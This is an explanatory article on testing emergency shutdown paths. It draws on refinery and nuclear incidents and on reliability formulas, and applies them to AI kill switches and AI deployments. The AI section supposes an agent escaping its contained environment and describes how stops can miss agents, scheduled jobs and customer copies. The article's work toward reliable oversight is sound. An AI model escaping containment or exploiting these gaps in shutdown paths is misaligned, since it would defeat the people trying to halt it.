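# Testing emergency shutdown: drills, chaos engineering and the case of AI systems

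## What an emergency shutdown path is and how it can be exercised

An emergency shutdown quickly and deliberately halts a process that has become dangerous or seems about to. Oil refineries, nuclear reactors and offshore platforms all have equipment for this, and in 2026 American lawmakers proposed that advanced AI systems should have it too. Engineers call the equipment an emergency shutdown system, while most other people call it a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the two as the same thing, a means of quickly halting processes that people believe are contributing to an ongoing harm.

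Ordinary operation gives little evidence of whether an emergency stop would work, because the stop is rarely used. The most convincing test is to stop the real system while it is working, which can be expensive and sometimes dangerous.

Strictly, the kill switch is only the command at the centre of a longer chain. That chain is the shutdown path, and it has six links:

- Detect: a sensor or a person notices that something is wrong.
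- Decide: a person, or a rule that people wrote in advance, settles that the process must stop.
- Command: someone presses the button, or automatic logic issues the signal.
- Deliver: the signal reaches every piece of equipment it is meant for.
- Take effect: the equipment responds and the activity ceases.
- Confirm: someone establishes, from evidence other than the command itself, that the activity has ceased and has not started again.

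### One refinery stop, link by link

On 21 June 2019 a corroded pipe elbow burst at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery, in a unit that used hydrofluoric acid, which can escape as a toxic cloud. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report, *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022), gives a timeline in fractions of a second, so readers can follow each step of the emergency shutdown.

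The elbow ruptured at 4:00:16 a.m. A vibration alarm sounded at that moment, and an acid detector went off five seconds later. The control room operator thought the first alarms meant that a pump had lost flow. A colleague at the unit radioed that the problem was bigger, but his words were garbled. At 4:02:06 the vapour cloud ignited and the camera pictures went black. A worker who had just escaped from the unit made the decision to shut down, telling the control room to dump the acid and stop everything.

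At 4:02:37 the operator gave the command to drain the acid into a separate drum. The command worked, and about 339,000 pounds of acid left the damaged unit. The operator had responded two minutes and 21 seconds after the release began, within the refinery's target of two minutes and 30 seconds.

Ten minutes later, the same operator tried from the control room to start the pumps for the water cannons that remove acid vapour from the air, but they did not start. The control connection to the pumps had failed at the moment of ignition, and the unit's backup power had failed nine seconds later. Fire kept a worker from reaching the pumps on foot. A shift supervisor in firefighting gear started one by hand at about 4:39.

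Confirmation was also unreliable. One vessel's pressure gauge gave its last reading just before ignition. Its level gauge then showed the contents falling by half in about 15 seconds, which the CSB thinks unlikely; the fire had probably corrupted the reading. Anyone who trusted that gauge would have believed the vessel was emptying. It ruptured at 4:22 and threw a 38,000-pound fragment across the Schuylkill River. Flame from the broken pipe had been heating the vessel, and nobody could cut off the fuel remotely because the large hydrocarbon vessels feeding the leak had no remotely operated isolation valves.

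The refinery's two minutes and 21 seconds covers detecting, deciding and commanding, but not the time the equipment took to respond. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has drafted a definition of response time for reactor safety equipment that includes this. It runs from when a measurement passes the trigger point at the sensor until the valves have moved and the pumps have reached their required pressure, including any delay in starting diesel generators. An operator who quotes a fast shutdown time could mean either measure, and the first doesn't show that anything had actually stopped.

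### Faults that show and faults that stay hidden

An emergency stop works only when it is needed, and engineers call each such occasion a demand. Other safety functions work all the time, such as the speed control of machinery, the burner control of furnaces and the fly-by-wire control of aircraft (Omron, *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*). The process industry's standard classes a function as "low-demand" if it faces no more than one demand a year, "high-demand" if it faces more, and "continuous" if it keeps the process safe as part of normal running (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025, *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*).

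The mode matters because it largely determines how people learn that something has broken. If a furnace's burner control fails, somebody notices because the furnace runs abnormally, but if its emergency shutoff valve seizes open, the furnace keeps running as before and the fault can go unnoticed.

*Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes between safe and dangerous failures. A safe failure may shut down the plant for no reason, which is a nuisance but is easy to notice. A dangerous failure may prevent the shutdown from working, and unless automatic diagnostics catch it, it stays hidden until a test is run or the shutdown is needed. The chance that the shutdown will fail when needed therefore grows with the time since the last good test. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*,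 a handbook on maintaining complex equipment, allows only four types of scheduled task, one of which is inspecting an item for failures that have already happened without the crew being able to tell.

Even in a system that runs all day, a failure can go unnoticed when two channels do the same job, because the other channel keeps working. Frequent demands still help, and Lundteigen and colleagues suggest that operators should count each successful response as evidence, alongside their regular tests. In their worked example, a pressure sensor, a logic unit and a valve protect a drum that collects waste gas. The valve, which has to move, is the least reliable part, with an illustrative rate of three failures per million hours, compared with one for the sensor and 0.1 for the logic unit that issues the command.

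The Philadelphia water pumps don't fit neatly into either category. Their connection failed because of the fire that made them necessary, so a test the week before would probably have succeeded.

### Five ways to exercise the path

*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reserves "test" for equipment and "exercise" for people working through a plan, though organisations use the words loosely. A shutdown path includes equipment and people, so it needs both tests and exercises. The options, roughly from least to most realistic, are a document review, a tabletop exercise, a component test, a drill and a live stop test.

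In a document review, people read the plan, the drawings and the contact lists to check that every link in the shutdown path exists and has an owner. A review takes little effort but proves little about whether the equipment works. It is, however, the natural way to find a missing link. Testing Philadelphia's valves, for example, would not have revealed that isolation valves had never been installed.

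In a tabletop exercise, the responsible people meet to talk through an imagined emergency. In more advanced versions, according to *Exercise Descriptions* from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, new messages change the scenario as the discussion goes on. The exercise is good practice for making decisions, and it tends to reveal disagreements about who may give the shutdown order. It gives no practice in detecting a problem, because the facilitator tells everyone what has gone wrong.

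A component test checks one part on its own. An engineer might feed a false reading to a sensor and see whether the alarm sounds, or close one valve and time it. HSE mentions some parts that are hard to test even this way, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which a full test would destroy, and components that engineers cannot test in the usual way while the plant is running. The NRC's definition permits measurement in "sequential, overlapping, or total steps", provided the steps add up to the whole response. Overlapping steps are safer, because if one test ends at a relay's input and the next begins at its output, neither test covers the relay.

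In a drill, people carry out the steps they would take in an emergency, on the real system or a copy. They raise the alarm, ring the duty manager, log in and send the shutdown command. FEMA uses the word more narrowly, for practising one function within one organisation, and has other names for larger rehearsals. In a functional exercise, for example, people work in real time, but organisers usually simulate the movement of staff and equipment.

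A live stop test sends the real stop command to the real system while it is working. It is the only test that exercises the command, its delivery, its effect and its confirmation together under working conditions.

| Exercise | Detect | Decide | Command | Deliver | Take effect | Confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | on paper | on paper | on paper | on paper | on paper | on paper |
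| Tabletop exercise | scripted | yes, in discussion | discussed | discussed | assumed | discussed |
| Component test | one sensor | no | one control | one connection | one device | one gauge |
| Drill | staged signal | yes | yes | real system or copy | often simulated | in part |
| Live stop test | only if unannounced | only if unannounced | yes | yes | yes | if someone checks independently |

A more realistic exercise does not necessarily test more of the shutdown path. A scheduled live stop during working hours, with everyone warned, leaves out noticing the problem and deciding to act, the two links that went worst in the first minutes at Philadelphia. A company can also run an excellent tabletop exercise and a full set of component tests without a command ever passing from its people to its machines.

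### What there is to stop in an AI deployment

An AI deployment is harder to map than a refinery's acid, which sits in vessels that appear on a drawing, because a model runs in several copies and its work can restart after a stop. A company that serves a large model runs copies of it on servers in several data centres, and each copy answers requests separately. Some requests come from agents, programs in which the model works through a task step by step with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent's program may run on a customer's computer, so cutting it off from the model can leave behind scripts that it has already started. A job scheduled for three in the morning will still start unless someone cancels it too. Some customers may also hold their own copies of the model on hardware the developer does not control, where the developer's shutdown command does not reach. Engineers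 would call anything that keeps running after the stop, or starts up again, residual activity.

Feldgoise and colleagues sort the ways to stop an AI system into intervention levels, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which AI systems act. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with technical control over the stop, who need not work for the model's developer. Each level also allows both narrow and broad actions. At the infrastructure level, someone can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. At the network level, someone can block one internet address or cut the connections between many.

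The appropriate measure depends on the incident. Against a criminal using a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking addresses, restricting access to the model's programming interface, blocking the software that connects the model to its tools, or disconnecting chips. If an agent has escaped its contained environment without the company's knowledge, the first step of the shutdown path has already failed, and the response may require several broader measures at once and more coordination between owners.

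Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a factory has one big switch, but that for AI the idea is more aspiration than reality. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation said that if a company controls the servers, "You literally unplug a cable," though this requires someone on site. He called stopping a system worldwide almost impossible. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers what a government could do and concludes that cutting power from the grid is at best a weak backstop, partly because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Backup power, whose failure disabled a safeguard at Philadelphia, can therefore prevent a shutdown when it works.

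Nitzberg also described a design in which each chip would stop unless it received a message from an authority every minute. A broken connection would then be noticed immediately because it would cause an unwanted shutdown, whereas a broken stop signal would go unnoticed until an emergency. The drawback is that any network fault could cause an outage.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Vermeer doubts that companies would use a switch, even one that is trivial to build, given what a shutdown costs them. A narrow order can also have a broad effect. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a US order of 12 June against foreign access to two Anthropic models became a de facto global shutdown.

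Feldgoise and colleagues end with questions for anyone about to give a shutdown order, which closely follow the steps of the shutdown path: where the incident is coming from, what is the least disruptive intervention that will halt it, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how anyone will verify the result. A company could answer all of these in a document, and the answers might be right. It could also offer minutes of a tabletop exercise, a log showing that the command went out, or a list of every server, agent, scheduled job and customer copy that stopped and stayed stopped. These provide very different grounds for confidence that the shutdown works.

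## Hidden failure: why a stop that is rarely used may not work

Even the best of that evidence becomes less reliable over time. A company that stopped every server, agent and scheduled job in a test last January knows only that its shutdown path worked then. By December a valve may have seized or a password expired without anyone noticing. Safety engineers have a short formula for how quickly a test loses its value. Two failures at a New Jersey nuclear plant in February 1983 are a good check on how far to trust that formula.

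### How quickly a good test goes stale

If one part of a stop, such as a valve, develops hidden faults at a steady average rate λ (lambda), the chance that it is already broken at time t after its last good test is 1 − e^(−λt). When that chance is small, it is very close to λt. For a valve that breaks once in ten years on average and passed its test six months ago, the chance that it is broken today is about 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

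Emergencies don't keep to the test calendar, so engineers want the average chance over the whole interval between two tests, T. The chance starts at zero just after a test, climbs in a nearly straight line to λT just before the next one, and drops back to zero when the test finds any fault and someone repairs it. A graph of this looks like the teeth of a saw, and the average height of a tooth is half its peak:

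average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), which comes very close to λT/2 when λT is small. For a part that breaks once in ten years on average, the numbers are:

| Time between tests | Chance it is broken just before a test | Average by λT/2 | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| One year | 9.5% | 5% | 4.8% |
| Ten years | 63% | 50% | 37% |

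After ten years without a test, the chance that the stop has failed is 63%, not 100%, because faults arrive at random. Some valves would have had two faults by then and others none. The shortcut is also very inaccurate by that point, so it suits only parts that people test much more often than they break.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, prefer this average as the measure for low-demand safety functions. The formula comes from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, and HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the conditions for using it. Repairs must take little time compared with the interval between tests, and demands must stay within the low-demand limit and come no more than twice as often as tests. If demands come more often, real emergencies start to reveal faults as tests would. The formula also assumes that each test finds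 every fault, because any fault it misses keeps the probability of failure from returning to zero.

Most importantly, somebody has to know the failure rate, λ. Operators have decades of failure records for valves and relays, but few organisations have counted how often their own stop procedures fail.

### Six links in a row, and a spare for each

A stop works only if every link of the shutdown path works. If each of the six links develops one hidden fault per ten years and is tested yearly, each works 95% of the time. All six work at once 0.95^6 of the time, or about 74%, so the stop would fail in roughly 26% of emergencies. Testing every link monthly would reduce that to 2.5%.

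Uneven testing makes the stop much less reliable than either figure suggests. If a company tests five links every month but has not tested the sixth for ten years, the chance that the stop fails is about 64%, almost all of it from the neglected link. More work on the other five would barely reduce that chance.

The usual remedy is a spare: two components, either of which can do the job. If they fail independently, the chance that both are broken at time t is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. With one fault per ten years and yearly tests, that is 0.33%, fifteen times better than a single component. (Squaring the 5% average would give 0.25%, which is too low. The two components go untested over the same months, so the time when one is most likely to be broken is also the time when the other is.)

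Independence is the weak point in this. A flood, a bad batch of parts or one technician's mistaken repair can disable both components together, and engineers call this a common-cause failure. The standard way to include it is the beta-factor model, which assigns a share β of each component's faults to causes that strike both at once. If tests find every fault, the version in Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a paper from the Japanese maker of control equipment, reduces to:

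average for a pair ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The second term is the single-component formula with the failure rate reduced to βλ. If β is 10% and tests are yearly, independent faults contribute 0.27% and shared faults 0.5%, so the pair fails on about 0.77% of demands, more than twice the rate if all faults were independent. With monthly tests, shared faults account for about 95% of the remaining failure probability. A third copy would shrink the first term further but leave the second unchanged.

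A chain of six links, each with a spare, would then fail about 4.5% of the time with yearly tests, far less than 26%. But this figure assumes the links fail independently. At Philadelphia, a single fire broke two links when it cut the control connection to the water pumps and probably corrupted a level gauge.

### Salem, February 1983

The emergency shutdown system at the Salem Nuclear Generating Station had a backup circuit breaker. A reactor stops when its control rods drop into the core, and the mechanisms that held up Salem's rods needed electric power. That power ran through two breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods and shut down the reactor, which nuclear engineers call a trip or scram.

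Two devices could open each breaker. The undervoltage attachment acted when it lost power, and the shunt trip acted when it received power. The automatic protection system signaled only the undervoltage attachments, while the manual switch in the control room worked both devices.

The first signs of trouble came from Unit 2, according to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983). One of its breakers failed a routine test on 20 August 1982, and staff replaced a coil, then reinstalled and retested the breaker. On 6 January 1983, Unit 2 was running at 46% power when it needed an automatic trip, according to the NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072*. One breaker stuck, but the other opened and stopped the reactor. The plant's owner, Public Service Electric and Gas, blamed dirt and corrosion in the undervoltage attachment. Workers cleaned, lubricated and readjusted it, and did the same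 to the attachments on Unit 1, with a representative of Westinghouse, the manufacturer, watching. On 20 February both Unit 1 breakers opened when required.

Two days later Unit 1 was starting up, at 20% power, when it lost one of its electrical supply lines. Alarms sounded, some instruments went dead and the water in the steam generators fell quickly. The shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator pulled the J-shaped handle off its switch by mistake and had to put it back before he could use it. At almost the same moment the protection system detected the low water and sent its own trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The manual trip followed about three seconds later and worked.

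The people in the room saw this as a successful manual trip. The company's *Licensee Event Report* (1983) to the NRC explains that the investigation therefore looked at the reasons for the manual trip. Nobody noticed the problem with the breakers, and the company restarted the reactor.

On 25 February, with the reactor at 12% power, the water level again fell low and both breakers stuck. This time the control room displays showed clearly that the protection system had sent a trip signal. NRC interviewers later found that the operators neither understood nor trusted those displays. They checked the state of the plant for themselves and tripped the reactor by hand after 25 seconds. It took them about half an hour to realise that the protection system had failed.

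An NRC team arrived the next day, and its questions led the company to reread the computer printout from 22 February. The printout showed the same failure, timed to the second. Early on, the NRC had remarked that the manual and automatic trips came too close together to tell which had stopped the reactor.

A demand is supposed to reveal a hidden fault, but the one on 22 February didn't, because the backup worked and nobody asked which device had stopped the reactor. A record that "the reactor stopped" would be the same whether the stop was healthy or had lost its whole automatic half. Confirmation, the last link of the path, has to cover how a system stopped as well as that it did.

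The later risk analysis in the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* (an LER is a licensee event report) estimated a 0.23% chance of core damage for each of the two events. Because automatic shutdown had failed, the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten. That figure is a default value, not a measurement of Salem's crew. The analysis also used the same model for the 25 February event, at 12% power, as for the other, at 20%. Low power leaves more margin, so the estimate for 25 February may be too high.

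### What the investigators found

Salem had no maintenance procedure for the breakers, and nobody had done preventive maintenance on them since they were installed. The company did not know about two 1974 Westinghouse bulletins on how to maintain the breakers. The breakers were also missing from the plant's master equipment list, which staff used to check whether a job affected safety. The January work orders classified the repair as unrelated to safety, and the quality assurance department never reviewed it.

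In *Salem Restart Evaluation*, Dircks (1983) sent the commissioners the NRC's final judgement that the main cause was excessive wear, accelerated by poor lubrication and maintenance. Dirt, nicked latches and more frequent operation than the designers intended had probably contributed. Westinghouse examined one of the attachments and concluded that neither its design nor its manufacture was at fault. But the NRC's consultant, Franklin Research Center, found rough latch surfaces on an original attachment, and Westinghouse had begun to hone those surfaces by hand in 1973. Westinghouse's conclusion therefore slightly understates its own responsibility, though maintenance still looks like the larger cause. When the NRC asked 50 facilities about the same device, only two sites other than Salem reported malfunctions (NRC, *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*).

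Nobody can fully settle the question, because the repair destroyed the evidence. Shortly after the second failure, staff lubricated all but one of the failed attachments, and investigators could not make the lubricated ones fail again. The remaining one was later damaged.

Before Salem could restart, the company had to fit new undervoltage attachments. Each had to trip 25 times at the manufacturer without a failure and ten more times on its breaker. The company also changed the operating procedure so that operators would trip the reactor by hand, without first assessing the plant, as soon as the displays showed that an automatic trip was due. All the licensed operators took a course on this. The NRC then looked at five of their exam papers, and only one listed the seven steps for a manual trip without error.

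The fine was $850,000, the largest the agency had imposed until then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. Wider rules followed on 8 July 1983, in the NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983). ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a foreseeable disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip. The letter went to every operator of a US power reactor and covered four areas:

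- After an unplanned shutdown, operators must understand its cause, and how the safety equipment responded, before they restart the plant.
- Documents must correctly identify the parts that a trip depends on, and the manufacturer's advice on them must be complete.
- Staff must test safety equipment after maintenance to show that it works.
- Trip systems must become more reliable, through preventive maintenance, tests while the reactor is running and, in plants like Salem, an automatic signal to the shunt trip as well.

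The rule on reviewing each shutdown would have revealed the breaker fault on 22 February. The shunt trip rule gave the automatic system a second, different device for opening the breakers, the one that had already shut down the plant twice. The NRC's *Issue 75* adds that tests must exercise the two devices independently, because otherwise a breaker could keep passing with only one of them working.

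*Issue 75* also lists two NRC bulletins, from 1977 and 1979, and a 1981 circular, all of which had warned reactor operators of closely related problems. Part of the agency's response to Salem was therefore to check that operators' replies to its bulletins were reviewed promptly.

### What Salem does to the formula

Within days of the second failure, NRC engineers were applying the formula to the breakers. In *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, Houston (1983) asked how often the plant would have to test them to keep the chance of a failed trip at three in 100,000.

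The test interval he calculated depended largely on whether he assumed the two breakers failed independently. Assuming they did, and using a record of 21 breaker failures in 220 reactor-years, he got a test every 35 days. Treating them as a single system that had failed once in 250 reactor-years, he got a test every six days. With Westinghouse's own failure data, the independent model gave an interval of two and a half years.

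Houston thought the results tended to support the company's proposal to test the undervoltage device every 31 days and the shunt trip every seven. The similarity between those intervals and his own is a coincidence. His figures of six and 35 days come from two assumptions about the same pair of breakers and do not correspond to the two devices, as he partly conceded when he wrote that the models did not separate the devices. He also wrote that the models might be "grossly oversimplified" and asked for a detailed analysis by reliability specialists.

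Together, his counts still give a rough β. Each reactor has two of these breakers, so 21 failures in 220 reactor-years is about one per breaker in 21 years. One double failure in 250 reactor-years is then about 8% of the rate for a single breaker. This estimate rests on one event, so the true share could easily be several times larger or smaller. But even at 8%, monthly tests would leave a chance of about 17 in 100,000 that a shared fault had disabled both breakers, more than five times the target. A different device triggered by the same automatic signal could have closed that gap, but better tests of two identical devices would not. In a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983), J. Ebersole suggested that the staff look for shared failures in all of a reactor's safety systems, rather than just the trip system.

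The breakers also violated the formula's assumption that a part either works or doesn't. Both opened properly on 20 February and both stuck on 22 February. At one fault per ten years, the chance that a given breaker develops a new fault in two days is about one in 1,800. It is far more likely that the worn latches were already sticking some of the time. If so, a successful test did not reset the probability of failure to zero. Franklin Research Center made the same point about the company's plan to let a device fail a few times during testing if enough successes followed. It said that a single failure "places the reliability of its function in doubt", and the NRC agreed.

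Then there is wear. In the formula, more tests are always better, because λ stays the same however often people use the part. Salem tested one of its two breakers through the undervoltage attachment every month, so each had its turn every two months, and also operated the breakers every week through the shunt trip. The NRC concluded that the periodic tests had been ineffective at detecting the kind of fault that mattered. The weekly exercise worked the breaker but not the device that the automatic signal relied on, and it added to the number of operations on a mechanism that was wearing out. (The right interval is a trade-off, since a test can do damage of other kinds too.)

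Frequent use did reveal the fault. Between August and February, breakers at the plant failed to open on four occasions, which gave far more warning than most operators of a rarely used stop will get. Staff treated the early failures as needing only cleaning and missed one altogether. In 1983 the NRC had wanted operators to find out how many operations a breaker could survive and replace it before then, but it dropped both demands in its 1992 supplement to *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*.

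### Faults that arrive with each release

Software does not wear out as a mechanical latch does. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* models safety software as having a fixed chance of failure at each demand, however many demands came before. The average probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, which takes account of repair times and proof tests, is mainly a measure for hardware. If a stop program and everything around it stayed exactly as they were when tested, an old test would be almost as informative as a new one.

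Companies change their software constantly, and any change might break the stop, so it makes sense to count releases since the last test instead of time. Suppose that each release has a 0.1% chance of breaking the stop. After n releases the chance that it is broken is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 63% for 1,000 releases. This matches the ten-year figure in the table because the expected number of faults is one in both cases. A company that releases ten changes a day reaches 1,000 releases in 100 days. If it drills the stop after every 100 releases, the chance rises to 9.5% just before each drill and averages just under 5%, about the same as for the valve with yearly tests.

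The 0.1% is only an assumption. A company can replace it with its own figure by testing the stop after every release for a few months, or after a sample of releases, and counting how many releases broke the stop.

Rarely used stops tend to fail for mundane reasons. An engineer renames a service, and the stop script keeps sending its command to the old name. A badly written script may report success because nothing by that name is running. A certificate or password that the script needs expires, which can break a stop that nobody has touched. Someone adds a new component and doesn't connect it to the stop, and this is the hardest fault to notice because every old part still passes its test. The one engineer who knew the procedure changes jobs, and the emergency contact list still has her number. Other safeguards fail in the same way. Facebook discovered a bug in the audit tool meant to block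 dangerous commands only when the tool let one through in 2021.

Redundancy also helps less here than it did at Salem. Two copies of the same stop program on two servers protect against a broken server, but they share every bug and probably every password, so β is close to 100% for most software faults. The equivalent of Salem's shunt trip would be a second route, such as cutting the network connection to the machines that run an AI model when the command to the model's own software fails. Different people should be able to use it with different credentials. If both routes begin with a login to the same company account system, an outage there disables both.

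Code doesn't wear out, so a company can use its stop as often as it likes and avoid Salem's trade-off between finding faults and causing them. The simplest way is to have staff use the emergency command for routine restarts, so that if a renamed service or an expired password breaks it, they soon notice and fix it. But routine restarts usually stop one group of servers at a time, so they give no practice in stopping everything at once. They also never reach agents on customers' computers or jobs scheduled to run overnight, where a fault can stay hidden for as long as it could in a seized valve.

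## Test fidelity: whether a test resembles the emergency

Test fidelity is how closely the conditions of a test match those of a real emergency. A routine restart is a low-fidelity test of an emergency stop, because an emergency stop is needed when something has already gone wrong. Passing a low-fidelity test is still useful evidence, but only about the things the test exercised.

The λT/2 formula ignores this problem because it assumes a perfect test. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that such a test must find every fault, take place under conditions identical to those of a demand, and cause no new faults, and that repairs must leave the part as good as new. They consider these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough to reality.

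### What an imperfect test leaves behind

Suppose a test can reveal only a share C of the hidden faults that a part develops. Those faults last until the next test at the latest, so they follow the old formula with the test interval T₁. The remaining faults build up until something more thorough happens, such as a full overhaul or a real demand. If that happens every T₂ years, the two contributions add up to:

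average probability of failure on demand ≈ CλT₁/2 + (1 − C)λT₂/2

Take the valve that breaks once in ten years on average and gets a test every year. If the test reveals 80% of its faults and an overhaul comes every ten years, the first term is 0.8 × 0.1 × 1/2, or 4%. The second is 0.2 × 0.1 × 10/2, or 10%. The valve therefore fails on about 14% of demands, compared with 5% for a perfect yearly test, and most of that 14% comes from the fifth of the faults that the test can't see. (The shortcut overshoots a little here. The exact average is 12.9%.)

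Each passed test is also weaker evidence than it seems. The day after this valve passes its fifth yearly test, there is still a 9.5% chance that it is broken.

| Test programme | Faults the test can reveal | Faults it cannot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly test revealing 80%, overhaul every ten years | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| The same test every month | 0.3% | 10% | 10.3% |
| Yearly test revealing 90% | 4.5% | 5% | 9.5% |
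| Yearly test revealing 80%, overhaul every five years | 4% | 5% | 9% |

Running twelve times as many tests helps less than running one slightly better test. People easily forget this because frequent tests produce a lot of reassuring records.

Some equipment never gets a full overhaul. For such equipment, Control Global's *SIS*, a trade article on testing, replaces T₂ with the "mission time", the period over which undetected faults stay in place. For a valve that serves 20 years without an overhaul, the second term alone is 20%. A real demand would end that period sooner only if the stop failed and somebody noticed what had failed, which the staff at Salem did not do the first time.

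The weak point of the formula is C, since somebody has to estimate the share of faults that a test would miss.

### Moving a valve part of the way

Engineers commonly choose a low C when they test a pipeline's shutoff valve. The valve stays open while the plant runs, and a full test means closing it, which usually stops production. Stopping and restarting a plant also carries risks. In a partial-stroke test, the valve moves perhaps 15% of the way towards closed and then returns, which is far enough to find out whether it is stuck but too little to disturb the flow.

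Rausand and Lundteigen work out what such a test is worth by splitting up the ways in which a valve can fail. They give each kind of fault a share of the total, using offshore failure records and expert judgement, and then estimate how much of it a partial stroke would reveal:

| Fault | Share of hidden faults | Share a partial stroke reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Does not start to move | 32% | 100% |
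| Starts late | 16% | 100% |
| Moves too slowly | 24% | 70% |
| Stops before it has closed | 8% | 0% |
| Closes but leaks | 20% | 0% |

Multiplying across and adding up gives a C of 65%. This is then reduced for doubts about the test itself, using a checklist that covers whether anyone has defined a pass, and whether the equipment measures how far the valve moved or only that it left its position and came back. The sample valve scores 89%, which lowers C to about 58%. The figures are illustrative, but any partial stroke will miss a valve that jams near the end of its travel.

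With one fault per ten years, a yearly full closure alone gives an average failure probability of 5%. Adding a monthly partial stroke reduces it to about 2.3%. The plant's owner could instead save money by keeping the 5% and stretching the interval between full closures to about two and a quarter years. Rausand and Lundteigen describe both strategies. With the longer interval, leaks and incomplete closures can go unnoticed for more than twice as long.

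The route the test command takes also matters. Some plants start the partial stroke test through the emergency system's own logic, and others use a separate vendor package. If the package moves the valve by its own route, the valve can pass every monthly test even when the emergency signal cannot reach it.

Engineers who use partial strokes at least know which faults they are leaving for later. The next three cases were worse because the people relying on the stop either did not know what their tests left out or did not think it would matter.

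### Browns Ferry: one rod at a time

On 28 June 1980 operators were shutting down Browns Ferry Unit 3, a boiling water reactor in Alabama, for maintenance. At about 30% power they scrammed it, which was the normal next step, but 76 of its 185 control rods, all on the east side of the core, did not go in fully. After a second scram 59 rods were still partly out, and after a third, 47. The fourth scram inserted the rest. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980), the sequence took about 15 minutes.

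Water pressure drives these rods in from below. As each piston rises, it pushes out about three quarters of a gallon of water. Each half of the core had its own set of pipes to receive this water, called the scram discharge volume, which should have been almost empty. Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, an analysis from the NRC's office for operating data, concluded that the east pipes already held a lot of water. They should have had room for about 300 gallons, but Lanik estimated that only about 40 gallons of space remained. When that filled up, the rods stopped. The pipes drained for a minute or so between scrams, so the rods could move a little further each time.

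Float switches in a tank were meant to detect water in these pipes and scram the reactor automatically when the tank held 50 gallons. But the tank stood on the west side, and water from the east pipes reached it through 150 feet of two-inch pipe that dropped less than two feet. The tank could drain faster than that pipe could fill it, so the east side could fill up while the tank stayed nearly dry, even with nothing blocked. Filling the tank to test the switches would not have exposed this problem.

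Testing the rods would probably not have revealed the water either. Owners of boiling water reactors have to test individual rods, each of which must go in within five seconds, according to *Fission Stories #60* (Lochbaum, 2011). A single rod needs less than a gallon of space, plus whatever leaks past its seals. With 40 gallons free, any one of the east-side rods would almost certainly have passed that morning, but all 92 or so together needed about 70 gallons even before leakage. When investigators later tested many of the stuck rods, they found no blockage in the rods' own exhaust lines.

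Nobody established where the water came from. The most likely cause is an obstruction in a drain or vent line, and Lanik thought that the first scram might have blown it clear or that staff might have removed it by accident while investigating. Lochbaum (2012), in *Fission Stories #107*, points out that an official study in the 1970s had put the chance of blocked discharge pipes interfering with a shutdown at less than one in ten million. One event isn't enough to produce a better estimate, but it is strong evidence that this one was too low.

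Lanik's office then found a second way to fill the pipes, and in some respects it was worse. Compressed air holds shut the valves that release water from the rod drives. If the air pressure sagged, many valves could open slightly and leak into the discharge pipes without moving the rods. In a bad case the leak could reach 370 gallons a minute, into pipes that held about 600 gallons, so within minutes the reactor could lose its ability to scram. Losing air pressure was not unusual, and it would probably upset the plant enough to require a scram while also preventing one. A scram test run at normal air pressure could not reveal this.

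The NRC's *Issue 41 BWR Scram Discharge Volume Systems* cites a bulletin on degradation of the discharge pipes dated 12 June 1980, 16 days before the Browns Ferry event, so the agency already knew the pipes could cause trouble. To get better evidence after the event, it gave every operating reactor of this type 20 days to perform two real scrams, one manual and one automatic, at normal operating temperature and pressure and with more than half the rods fully withdrawn. Staff had to time the rods, measure how quickly the tank filled and check for leftover water. Tests at two other reactors, Dresden Unit 3 and Browns Ferry Unit 1, drew attention to how much the pipes relied on proper venting, and the NRC ordered plants with similar pipes to keep a vent open to the building's air at all times.

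### Deepwater Horizon: the wrong command every week

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and the explosions and fire killed 11 people. The last barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of sealing devices on the seabed. One of these, the blind shear ram, had blades that could cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. The crew tested the preventer's components every week, but according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), those tests could not have found the faults in its emergency systems.

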